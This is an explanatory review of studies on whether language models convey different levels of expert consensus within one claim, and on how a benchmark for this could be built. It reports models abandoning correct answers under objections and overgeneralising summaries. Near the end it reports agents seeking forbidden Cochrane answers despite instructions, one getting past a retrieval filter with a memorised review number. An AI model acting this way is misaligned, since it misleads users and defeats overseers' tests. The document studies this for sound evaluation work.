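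Becoming more assertive when a user objects is safe only when the whole claim is settled. If a user doubts both that humans are warming the planet and that this will wreck the economy, a model that answers every doubt with more certainty will be overconfident about the second part, even though it is right about the first. Neither experiment presented both parts together, so neither shows whether an objection to one part changes a model's confidence in the other.

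### When should a model change its answer?

The users in both experiments were always wrong, so a model that ignored every objection would have looked ideal, but real users are sometimes right. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026) measured whether models change their wrong answers more readily than their right ones.

The study used 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with a passage of evidence. After a model answered, it was either invited to reconsider, told that another assistant disagreed, or told that an assistant specialised in the field disagreed. The other assistant gave no reasons, and it always took the opposite side, so it was right whenever the model had been wrong.

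Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. If an objection makes it abandon 10 per cent of its right answers, it loses nine. To make up for that, it would have to correct nine of its ten wrong answers. Correcting wrong answers twice as often as it abandons right ones, at 20 per cent, would gain only two, and its score would fall from 90 to 83. In general, if a share *a* of the first answers is right, revision improves accuracy only when:

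rate of changing wrong answers ÷ rate of changing right answers > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

The more accurate a model is initially, the more selective it has to be about changing its answers. Disagreement from an assistant presented as a specialist lowered the accuracy of all five models in the main experiment by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 16.9 per cent of its correct answers when the specialist disagreed, compared with 10.0 per cent when the other assistant had no credentials.

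Tang and Lin also tested four newer models on 250 questions. GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash lost accuracy too, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not, because it was selective enough about which answers to change.

The invitation to reconsider is a useful control for any test of objections. Models sometimes change an answer just because someone asks again, and without this control a tester would wrongly attribute those changes to the objection. The same approach would work for confidence ratings if the tester compared each rating's distance from the expert label before and after the follow-up, and included objections that point towards the label as well as away from it.

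### Claims that are partly right

Users also press their views by building them into a question. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into increasingly insistent requests, from asking whether the claim is true to demanding a report that confirms it. A language model then classified each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral.

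With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with 84 per cent of false claims when the question was neutral, but with only 59 per cent when the user demanded a report. As with the order to "rate it accordingly", some of the drop may have occurred because the model was following an instruction to write, not because its judgement changed.

Some of the claims had the label "mixed", meaning neither simply true nor simply false, which makes them the nearest thing in these studies to layered claims. A response was correct if it was neutral, and "neutral" included responses that agreed with one thing and disagreed with another. The table shows the share of correct responses, averaged over all levels of insistence:

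| Model | False claims | Mixed claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 63.3% | 22.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium reasoning | 68.3% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 71.6% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 73.2% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no reasoning | 68.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 73.7% | 3.9% |

Reasoning made all three models better at rejecting false claims, but it also made them more decisive in general, and they took a side on mixed claims too. The user's insistence doesn't explain this, because Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning was correct on only 4.4 per cent of mixed claims even when the question was neutral.

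The figures for mixed claims are less reliable than the others. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 160 of these claims, and the researchers compared the judging model's verdicts with people's only on true and false claims. The model was also less accurate at recognising neutral responses than the other two kinds. A neutral verdict could mean either that a response confirmed one part of a claim and rejected another or that it took no position.

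## Do models keep the parts apart in ordinary answers?

A model can pick the right confidence level from a list and still fail to convey it in a paragraph. Suppose a tester asks how confident climate scientists are that hurricanes have become more frequent, and the model answers "low", as the IPCC does. A user then asks it whether climate change is making hurricanes worse, and it replies, "Yes, storms are becoming wetter, stronger and more frequent." This reply would mislead the user about frequency, even though the model answered the tester's question correctly.

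In a rating task, the tester isolates one part of the claim, signals that confidence matters and supplies the words to choose from. In an ordinary answer, the model has to decide on its own which parts to mention, find wording for each and keep the confidence it expresses in one part from carrying over to the next. Researchers have tested some of these steps separately, though mostly on single findings rather than layered claims.

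### Summaries that claim more than the study

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether models keep the limits that researchers put on their conclusions. They collected 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, plus 100 full medical articles, and had ten models write 4,900 summaries. They called a conclusion "generalised" if it had any of three features, shown here with invented examples:

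| Feature | Restricted conclusion | Generalised conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a whole category | Most of the 300 patients on the drug slept better | The drug improves sleep |
| Uses the present tense | Patients on the drug slept better | Patients on the drug sleep better |
| Gives advice | The drug helped patients sleep | Doctors should prescribe the drug for insomnia |

The last kind matters most for layered claims, because it adds a recommendation that the researchers may have deliberately left out.

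In one case, researchers concluded that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses and the time limit. It also added a claim about safety, which needs its own evidence.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries did:

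| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model tested this way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may prompt models to produce them, but they didn't test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76 per cent.

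Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet only narrowly met that standard. It produced 40 generalised summaries, while ChatGPT-4.5, which did differ significantly, produced 41. Both counts were about twice that of the original abstracts.

For the full articles, the comparison included summaries by medical experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 40 per cent of the experts' summaries were generalised, for example, this ratio would imply 76 per cent for the models, just under twice the experts' share. The experts were writing for other doctors, so a university press office might generalise more.

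Peters and Chin-Yee's test measures wording and doesn't judge whether the evidence justified a broader statement, so changing "was associated" to "is associated" counts as overgeneralising even if the evidence supports the change. This is a reasonable standard for a summary, which should stay close to its source, but the percentages don't show how often models were more confident than experts. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

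Many of the overgeneralised statements contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may". For example, "This drug may help people with diabetes" hedges whether the drug works, but still refers to people with diabetes in general. A model can therefore add a hedge and still leave out the limits on which people a finding applies to.

### Who reads a plain statement most broadly?

A generic, such as "statins prevent heart attacks", is a statement about a whole category without a word like "some" or "most". This example could mean that statins help nearly everyone or only many people. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how different readers interpret such statements.

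The team took 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine and wrote each in three ways: as a generic, in the past tense, and with "might" or "the study suggests". On five-point scales, 432 people rated how broadly each conclusion applied and how credible it was. Of these, 192 were laypeople and 240 had graduate or professional degrees. The team also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The table shows how far each group's ratings of the generics were from those of laypeople:

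| Group | How broadly it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Laypeople read the generics more broadly than the researchers did, and the models read them more broadly still. The gap between biomedical researchers and DeepSeek was about one point on a five-point scale. A researcher might write "statins prevent heart attacks" with a particular group of patients in mind, and a model might then repeat the sentence word for word to a reader who applies it to everyone.

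The past tense also narrowed psychologists' readings more than laypeople's, while it narrowed the models' readings less than laypeople's or not at all. A model may therefore miss a limit that a specialist would see when a text uses "reduced" instead of "reduces".

These ratings don't show how the models would write ordinary answers. The fifty runs of ChatGPT-5 are also repeated samples from one system rather than independent readers, so the results may not hold for other models.

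### Do models use probability words as people do?

To mark one part of a claim as less certain, a model needs words that readers will understand. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, drew on decades of psychology research to list 115 expressions with the numbers people attach to them, from 0 for "impossible" through 0.5 for "toss-up" to 0.99 for "definite". They then had models answer questions using such words and checked whether answers with more confident wording were more often correct.

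On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's words separated right answers from wrong ones better than two standard measures of a model's uncertainty did, but on school maths problems they did worse than chance. Duan and colleagues also found that models often attach much less uncertainty to words like "possible" than people do.

Anyone converting words into numbers therefore has to choose between two sets of values. A table of human meanings shows what a reader will take from the answer. Estimating the model's own confidence requires values fitted to that model, and Duan and colleagues calculate these from how often its answers are right when it uses each word. The human table is better for checking whether an answer conveys expert opinion, because readers don't have the fitted values.

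With either table, a tester who averages the values of the words in an answer, as Duan and colleagues do, loses the difference between the parts of a layered claim. For example, "It is definite that humans are warming the planet, and a toss-up whether this will ruin the economy" contains words with values of 0.99 and 0.5. Their average is 0.745, which is wrong for both parts.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the opposite step, from numbers to words. They gave nine models 100 simulated forecasts, each a set of 100 probabilities clustered more or less tightly around a central value such as 75 per cent. For each forecast, the models chose one of seven likelihood terms, which match the IPCC's standard terms, and rated how certain the forecast was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain".

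The models usually chose the same word when they saw the same forecast again, but their words didn't reliably match the numbers. They did much worse on certainty than on likelihood. Their choices could also change with the setting, such as cancer or a restaurant, even though the numbers didn't. When the researchers supplied the central value and a measure of the forecast's precision, the setting mattered less, but the models still chose words poorly. They therefore seem to have trouble choosing the word, apart from any trouble with the statistics.

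The two tasks resemble the IPCC's scales for likelihood and confidence, so the models' weakness on certainty is worrying if they have to explain a finding such as "likely, with medium confidence". But the test design may have exaggerated that weakness. Models lost marks for leaving words unused, yet "completely uncertain" hardly fitted any of the clusters, because even the widest had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points.

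The likelihood scoring was also lenient because it checked only the order of the terms. A model that called every chance of 65 per cent or more "virtually certain" could score perfectly if it used the six weaker terms in order for smaller chances. Six of the nine models were small, with eight billion parameters or fewer.

A model might still be understandable if it used "perhaps" in its own way, as long as it did so consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the question again several times and counting how many of the new answers didn't contradict the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given hedge.

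These averages predicted GPT-5's confidence on new questions from the same set with a typical error of 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different set of questions, the error rose to 0.26. So "probably" may express a different level of confidence in a sentence about physics than in one about economics. This is a problem for layered claims, whose parts often come from different fields.

Most models' hedges seemed to fall in a fairly stable order, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average correlation between rankings on different question sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether a model hedges may therefore be a better sign of its confidence than which hedge it picks.

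### Checking each claim against documents

One way to score free text is to compare each claim in it with a set of documents. Most such checks accept a claim if any document supports it, even if another contradicts it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, count the contradictions too. A language model splits an answer into single claims, then labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. Two scores follow:

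count score = claims with documents on both sides ÷ all claims

ratio score = average over all claims of contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

Lower is better for both. Here is an invented answer with two claims, checked against five documents:

| Claim | Supporting | Contradicting | Both sides? | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change makes hurricanes wetter | 5 | 0 | No | 0 |
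| Climate change makes hurricanes more frequent | 3 | 2 | Yes | 0.4 |

The count score is 0.5 and the ratio score is 0.2. The model could improve both to zero by replacing the second claim with "Some studies find that hurricanes are becoming more frequent, while others find no trend." A document counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of it, so all five documents would support the new claim.

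Liu and colleagues checked their method on 2,293 examples already labelled for whether the documents conflicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which does the labelling in their method, matched the existing labels 93 per cent of the time. It missed about a tenth of the conflicts and rarely reported one that wasn't there. Of 50 mismatches the team examined, 28 came from mistakes in the original labels.

The team then gave three models 100 contested questions, with passages on both sides of each. These are the count scores under an ordinary prompt and two prompts that encouraged balance:

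| Model | Ordinary | Balanced | Strongly balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half the claims in the models' answers had documents on both sides, and asking for balance barely helped. The stronger request made Qwen's score worse. The ratio scores under the ordinary prompt, which were between 0.146 and 0.171, imply that fewer than a third of the relevant documents contradicted a typical disputed claim. Many of these conflicts were therefore lopsided, but the count score is the same for a nine-to-one split as for an even one.

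The method counts documents, which is a bigger problem for measuring agreement with experts. Suppose a search returns four scientific reports and one blog post that denies humans are warming the planet. An answer that plainly says humans are the cause would count as conflicted. "Most sources blame humans, but some disagree" would score zero, the best possible result, even though it is false balance. The passages in this test came from Google searches, which don't show how expert opinion is divided. ConflictScore could still help with layered claims if a tester chose documents that represent expert opinion, such as the assessments behind each expert label.

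### Counting hedges

Counting hedging words takes less work. Madras and colleagues describe an automated suite for auditing how models hedge on both controversial and settled topics, but their experiment covers only the controversial ones. In it, Gemini 3.5 Flash audited GPT-4o-mini. It proposed a pattern, such as a topic on which GPT-4o-mini might sound too sure, then wrote 20 questions to test it. It could ask 600 questions in all.

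A pattern counted as a discovery if the model gave answers with no hedging words significantly more than 33 per cent of the time. The team chose this threshold because they assumed that a well-calibrated model would hedge on contested topics at least two-thirds of the time. That figure was their own judgement and was not based on expert labels.

The team's method found about 12 patterns per run, and nearly all of them held up when the auditor tested each with 100 new questions. When the team instead asked GPT-4o-mini to describe its own behaviour, it gave an average of 7.5 patterns per run, of which fewer than one held up. Asking a model when it hedges is therefore a poor substitute for reading its answers, at least with this small and fairly old model.

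Finding overconfidence on contested topics is useful, but a model could pass this audit by hedging everything. Testing settled topics too would catch that, but a count for the whole answer still can't show which part of a layered claim the model hedged. Here are two invented answers to the question "Is climate change making hurricanes wetter and more frequent?"

> Climate change is making hurricanes wetter. It may be making them more frequent.

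> Climate change may be making hurricanes wetter. It is making them more frequent.

The IPCC has high confidence that human-caused climate change increases the heavy rain in these storms, and low confidence in any long-term trend in their number. The first answer hedges the claim about their number, while the second hedges the claim about rain and so reverses the experts' judgement. Counting hedges or averaging the probability words would not detect this difference, because each answer has two sentences and one "may", and both use the same probability words.

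To measure placement, a tester could take the share of contested parts that a model hedges and subtract the share of settled parts that it hedges. With the rain as the settled part and the number of storms as the contested one, the possible results are:

| Answer | Hedges | Settled part hedged | Contested part hedged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 0% | 100% | +100 |
| Second answer | 1 | 100% | 0% | −100 |
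| Hedges both | 2 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Hedges neither | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The last two rows have the same difference but opposite faults. Hedging both parts casts doubt on the settled one, while hedging neither makes the contested one sound certain. The tester should therefore report both shares along with the difference.

A hedge in the right place can still misstate the evidence. "May be making them more frequent" suggests an increase, but a low-confidence rating doesn't indicate a direction. "Scientists can't yet tell whether the number of storms has changed" would be more accurate, although a program searching for "may" and "might" wouldn't count it as a hedge.

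### Scoring climate answers more broadly

Other tests treat hedging as one feature of a good climate answer. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian et al., 2023) sets out a framework for rating both how an answer presents information and how well it reflects what is known. The second group of criteria includes accuracy, completeness and the treatment of uncertainty. Because uncertainty is a separate criterion, an accurate answer can still lose marks for sounding too sure. But one rating for a whole answer has the same weakness as a hedge count. A middling mark for uncertainty could mean that the answer is slightly too confident throughout, or that its confidence is right about the warming and badly wrong about the damage.

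*EcoEval*, by Lechtenboerger, Pataranutaporn and Maes, tests three other aspects of climate communication: whether models give correct information and correct users' misconceptions, whether they avoid producing fabricated climate content, and whether they express balanced views on climate policy. Eight commercial models differed substantially in the views they expressed on policy, in how readily they agreed with users, and in how readily they generated misinformation.

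Keeping facts and policy apart is helpful because balance is good in answers about policy but can be a fault in answers about facts. A model that presents several views on closing coal plants treats a question of values fairly, but giving the same treatment to the human cause of warming creates false balance. A user who asks about both in one question needs the model to switch standards partway through its answer.

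### How much should a model hedge?

People who want models to hedge less can cite readers' reactions. In the study by Peters and colleagues, adding "might" or "the study suggests" lowered a conclusion's credibility by 0.14 points on average. Some participants found "might" empty, and one wrote that a researcher "doesn't need any study at all to say that". ChatGPT-5's output included a similar reason for preferring plain statements, that hedging can "dilute the message" for readers without expertise. Readers may mistake a settled finding for an open question if a model hedges it.

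Answers from the same participants support more hedging. Asked how to report a statistically significant result of medium size, 64 per cent of them chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6 per cent chose the plain "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the plain version 52 per cent of the time. Laypeople also read generics more broadly than the researchers did, so removing a hedge may mislead lay readers most.

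Models may also make scientists' writing less cautious when they help with it. *SciZoom* (2026) found 22.8 per cent less hedging language in the abstracts of machine-learning papers after ChatGPT came into use, while assertive language stayed about the same. But the study covers only one field, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of models from other changes in how researchers write.

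These arguments conflict only if a model has to be equally cautious throughout an answer. One participant preferred "suggests" for a result from a single study of one population, as opposed to a conclusion drawn from a whole body of evidence. By that reasoning, "a trial suggests that the drug works" is fair, but "studies suggest that humans are warming the planet" understates what experts know. Dropping "may" from "warming may wreck the world economy" would overstate what they know.

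A model can also limit a claim without hedging it. Conclusions in the past tense seemed 0.36 points less general than generics, but slightly more credible. "The drug lowered blood sugar in teenagers over 26 weeks" is narrower and more informative than "the drug may help people with diabetes". For predictions, a model can give the experts' range or explain what they don't know.

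## How can a test of whole layered claims be built?

No published test appears to score whether a model separates the levels of consensus within a single claim. The audit suite by Madras and colleagues covers both disputed and settled topics, but it compares answers across topics, not across the parts of one claim.

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, come close to testing whole layered claims. Their benchmark, SciConBench, asks AI agents medical questions that Cochrane reviewers have already answered. It splits the agents' and reviewers' conclusions into single facts and counts how many match. An agent would lose marks either for stating a weak finding too confidently or for leaving it out, and the score doesn't show which error occurred.

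The design below is therefore a proposal assembled from existing methods, and nobody has run it as a whole.

### Choosing the claims

The best source of test items is passages in which experts gave different labels to assertions about the same subject. Lacombe and colleagues found 19 such sentences among their 300 test items, and Lu also found some, but both scored the halves as separate questions. A test of layered claims would keep the halves together in one question.

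The heavy rain of tropical cyclones (high confidence) and their total number (low confidence) make a good pair for a layered claim. The labels are two levels apart, so a second team of experts would be unlikely to reverse them. Both labels come from the same volume, so the difference doesn't reflect the habits of two working groups. Because both parts are about cyclones, a model can't tell them apart just by knowing that cyclone research is contested.

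Cochrane reviews that give each outcome a separate GRADE rating are another source. AI agents often lose this detail. Jung and colleagues read 30 of the agents' conclusions closely and found that many merged findings about separate outcomes into one broad statement. In one case, Cochrane reviewers had concluded that programmes for young children with obesity "may slightly improve" quality of life. The agent wrote that these programmes reduce obesity and consistently improve activity, diet and knowledge.

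### Splitting them

When a layered claim is split, each piece has to make sense on its own. In CREDENCE, Tran and colleagues set four requirements for a good split: each piece makes at most one assertion; the pieces together cover the original claim; every name, date and number is kept; and no two pieces repeat each other. A language model proposes the pieces, and a program checks every requirement except coverage.

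When a piece fails, the program can split it at a grammatical boundary or the model can try again. On 100 sentences in the style of social media, 13.8 per cent of the pieces from Phi-3-mini, the smallest model tested, still contained more than one assertion. The program's rules cut this to 5.7 per cent, and the model's retries cut it to 7.2 per cent. On 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, the rules changed nothing, while the retries raised the figure from 4.7 to 7.2 per cent. The Wikipedia result is the better guide because Tran and colleagues created the social-media-style sentences with the same logic as their rules.

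Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no double assertions on the social-media sentences, so grammar is unlikely to be the main difficulty for a current model. Preserving meaning is harder. Tran and colleagues split "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" into "The database crashed at 09:18 UTC" and "The website went offline." They point out that the second sentence has lost its time. The split also loses the claim that the crash caused the outage, yet both sentences pass the program's checks.

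The same split would ruin a climate test. It would turn "The planet is warming because humans burn fossil fuels" into "The planet is warming" and "Humans burn fossil fuels," dropping the claim that humans cause the warming, which is the part people argue about.

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives an example of splitting a claim while keeping the link between its parts. It splits "Company X acquired two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare" into the purchases and the assertion that they were part of the expansion. The program keeps splitting until a piece yields nothing further, up to 20 attempts. It then judges the whole claim, which counts as fully supported only if every part is. That rule is useful for catching fabrication, but a claim with one weak part gets the same verdict as a claim with only weak parts.

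For a layered claim, a tester should make each causal link a part of its own, and repeat any place, period or condition in every part that depends on it. The hurricane claim then has these parts:

- Human-caused climate change increases the heavy rain that tropical cyclones bring.
- The total number of tropical cyclones worldwide has changed over the long term.

### Checking the split and removing clues

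Language models can save an expert time by splitting text into parts, but they can't replace the expert. Two doctors checked 469 facts extracted by Jung and colleagues' program and found 96.4 per cent faithful to the source. At that rate, if errors are independent, about one in ten three-part claims would contain an unfaithful part. A test with a few hundred claims is small enough for a specialist to check every part, as the specialist on Koneru and colleagues' team did for 770.

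A second opinion on the labels would also help. For *SFBench* (2026), ten specialists wrote new scientific claims and rated how feasible each was on a five-level scale. Another specialist then rated each claim and noted any questions. If one rating was positive and the other negative, the claim's writer revised the wording, and changed the rating if the feedback justified it. The team learned that each claim had to include any assumption other experts might not share.

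A tester could show a second expert the rewritten parts of a claim without their labels and ask the expert to rate each one. If the expert ranks them in the opposite order from the published labels, the rewriting may have changed the meaning. But removing every claim on which the experts disagree would leave only the easy ones, so the tester should publish how many they removed.

The tester must also remove the parts' labels and any phrases that reveal them, such as "limited evidence". It is simplest to choose parts without likelihood terms, because removing those terms often changes the finding. Finally, the tester can run a keyword program like the one o3 wrote for ClimateX. If the program orders the parts correctly more often than chance, the wording still contains clues.

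### Writing the whole claim

The whole claim should sound like something a person would say, with every part stated equally firmly:

> Hurricanes bring heavier rain because of climate change, and their number has changed over the long run.

Small changes in wording can invalidate the labels. "There are more of them" is a stronger claim than the one the IPCC rated, which was about whether there was any trend. "Climate change has altered their number" adds a cause. The word joining the parts also matters, because "but" suggests that the parts differ and "so" adds an inference.

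The order and grammar should vary as well, because a model may judge a claim by its most noticeable part. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, tested this with claims about clinical trials, tables and charts. In ordinary tests of fact-checking, a false claim usually has an error in its main assertion, such as a wrong number. The team had GPT-5 mini write claims whose main assertion was correct but which were wrong about something less prominent, usually how several facts fit together. People then removed the ambiguous ones. The table shows the share of false claims that three of the models correctly rejected:

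| Model | Trials, obvious error | Trials, less obvious error | Charts, obvious error | Charts, less obvious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% | 88.7% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% | 86.2% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6% | 73.9% | 87.3% | 60.6% |

All eight commercial models did worse on all three kinds of material when the error was less obvious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems fairly robust, but it accepted only 52.6 per cent of the true claims about charts, so some of its success comes from rejecting claims in general.

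Liu and colleagues conclude that models check the most noticeable part and stop there. But the less obvious errors were also harder to detect, because finding them often required combining several facts. Giving the models the separate facts didn't reliably help, but explaining how they fitted together did. This difficulty may therefore account for much of the gap.

A layered claim allows a cleaner comparison, because the tester can change which part is prominent and leave the parts themselves alone:

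> Hurricanes, whose number has changed over the long run, bring heavier rain because of climate change.

> Hurricanes, which bring heavier rain because of climate change, have changed in number over the long run.

If a model is more confident in the claim about the number of storms when it appears in a subordinate clause, as in the first version, the model is probably extending its confidence in the main clause to that claim.

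Telling a model to list a claim's parts does not reliably fix its errors. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to list the parts and reject the claim unless all had support, it caught more of the less obvious errors but also rejected more true claims. When they told it to list the parts and accept the claim unless something contradicted it, it was more lenient than without a list.

### Asking alone, together and in free text

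The tester should ask about each claim in three ways. Asking about each part in a new conversation shows how the model rates that part on its own. Showing the whole claim and asking for a rating of every part shows whether the other parts change that rating. Asking "Is this true?" and letting the model answer freely shows what a user would learn.

Some claims should be controls, whose parts all have the same label. Ratings may change just because a question is longer, and controls reveal by how much. These invented averages use the scale from 0 (low) to 3 (very high):

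| Kind of claim | Part | Alone | Together | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered | Settled | 2.6 | 1.9 | −0.7 |
| Layered | Contested | 0.8 | 1.3 | +0.5 |
| Control | Settled | 2.6 | 2.4 | −0.2 |
| Control | Contested | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 |

The settled parts dropped 0.7 of a level beside contested parts and 0.2 beside other settled parts. The difference, 0.5, is the effect of doubt spreading from the contested parts. By the same subtraction, certainty spreading from the settled parts raised the contested parts by 0.4.

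Controls also reveal when a model has learned to vary its ratings whenever it sees a list. Such a model would do well on the layered claims but would also vary its ratings on the controls, where the experts saw no differences.

### Scoring separation

The usual scores for single statements can miss separation completely. Here the experts rate three parts of one claim 3, 2 and 1:

| | Ratings | Exactly right | Average error | Bias | Pairs in the right order |
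|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3, 2, 1 | | | | |
| Model A | 2, 2, 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Model B | 3, 1, 0 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 3 of 3 |

The models tie on accuracy and average error, and model A looks better on bias. Yet model A sees no difference between the parts, while model B puts all of them in the right order. To capture this, the tester compares every pair of parts that the experts rated differently:

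separation = (pairs in the right order − pairs in reverse order) ÷ all such pairs

Model A scores 0, model B scores 1, and a model that answered 1, 2, 3 would score −1. This measure, called Somers' D, requires no assumption about the distance between levels, so it also works for a claim that combines an "unequivocal" finding, which has no label, with a low-confidence one.

The order alone doesn't show whether the differences are the right size. Model B separates the parts but exaggerates the differences, putting three levels between the first and last parts where the experts put two. Its slope for this claim is 1.5, while model A's is 0 and the ideal is 1. Model B also rates two of the parts too low. A tester should therefore report separation, slope and bias together.

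It is important to calculate the slope within each claim before combining claims. Take a model that knows only that physics is more settled than economics:

| Claim | Experts' ratings | Model's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Economics | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Across all four parts the slope is 0.8, which looks excellent. Within each claim it is 0.

If a model answers in percentages, a difference of one point can decide the order of its ratings. Repeating each question several times shows how much the ratings vary by chance, and the tester can count differences smaller than that variation as ties.

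### Can a model judge the free text?

Reading hundreds of answers takes people a long time, so a tester will want a language model to read some of them. But models don't choose options like "mixed" often enough when asked for a verdict on a whole claim.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models 150 claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The models saw the evidence and could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". Their detailed instructions explained when to choose "conflicting", told them not to reduce such cases to "refuted", and gave three examples. Xu also tried a version that only named the options, with a short description of each. The table shows how often each model still answered "supported" or "refuted":

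| Model | Detailed instructions | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% |

The models had often detected the conflict. In a new conversation, Xu asked whether the evidence contained material on both sides and requested a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. The check was too unreliable to interpret for the other two models.

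Asking a model to list the evidence on each side before giving its verdict helped only partly. GPT-5.6 Terra made 17 fewer one-sided errors but also called 11 more of the 100 one-sided claims "conflicting". When an older panel of three models decided by majority vote, 13 of its 27 errors involved overruling a model that had not taken a side.

Some of the errors may come from the dataset. Two people applied Xu's written rules to 20 of the claims. One thought the verdict should preserve the conflict in three cases and the other in two, with no overlap. One of the dataset's "conflicting" claims is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. Its evidence refutes this for healthy people but qualifies this for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. "Refuted" is a defensible answer for most wearers, but a single verdict can't express the exception.

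A judging model should rate one part of the claim at a time. The tester could give it the answer and one part, and ask it to quote the words that bear on that part and choose the level of confidence they convey. If the answer doesn't mention the part, the judge should record that instead of guessing. The tester can then score separation as before, which shows better than a count of hedges where the answer is firm and where it is cautious.

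The judge's labels also need checking against people's. Doctors working with Jung and colleagues decided whether a Cochrane review supported, contradicted or didn't support each of 129 facts. They agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 mini agreed with each of them about 70 per cent of the time. The model therefore matched a doctor about as often as another doctor did, but it still differed on nearly a third of the labels.

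Testers should also keep the judge's exact setup fixed. When Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt, it gave different verdicts on 22 per cent of the claims.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

A model that can search the web may find the expert labels, which probably explains much of Gemini's score of 89.3 per cent on ClimateX. Preventing this takes more than instructions. SciConBench tells agents not to use Cochrane reviews, but Jung reports in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that they looked for them anyway.

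The benchmark therefore filters what the agent retrieves from the web. It blocks search results from Cochrane's sites, results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their titles, and anything published after the review. It also blocks any page whose text contains the review's title or the word "Cochrane". For five of the models, the filter blocked material in 50 to 82 per cent of Google searches.

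Every system scored lower with the filter on. The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, fell from 0.508 to 0.337 on a scale where 1 means that a conclusion is fully correct and complete. Jung and colleagues attribute much of the higher score to the system finding the review instead of working out the answer. The filter also blocks many good medical papers because they mention Cochrane, which may explain some of the fall. But about 93 per cent of the blocked material that the team sampled did contain leaks.

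No filter blocks every leak. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had memorized one review's identifying number and used it to fetch the text through a medical database, a route the filter didn't yet cover. The team has since blocked that route. The remaining leaks in the team's sample were indirect, such as news reports about a review.

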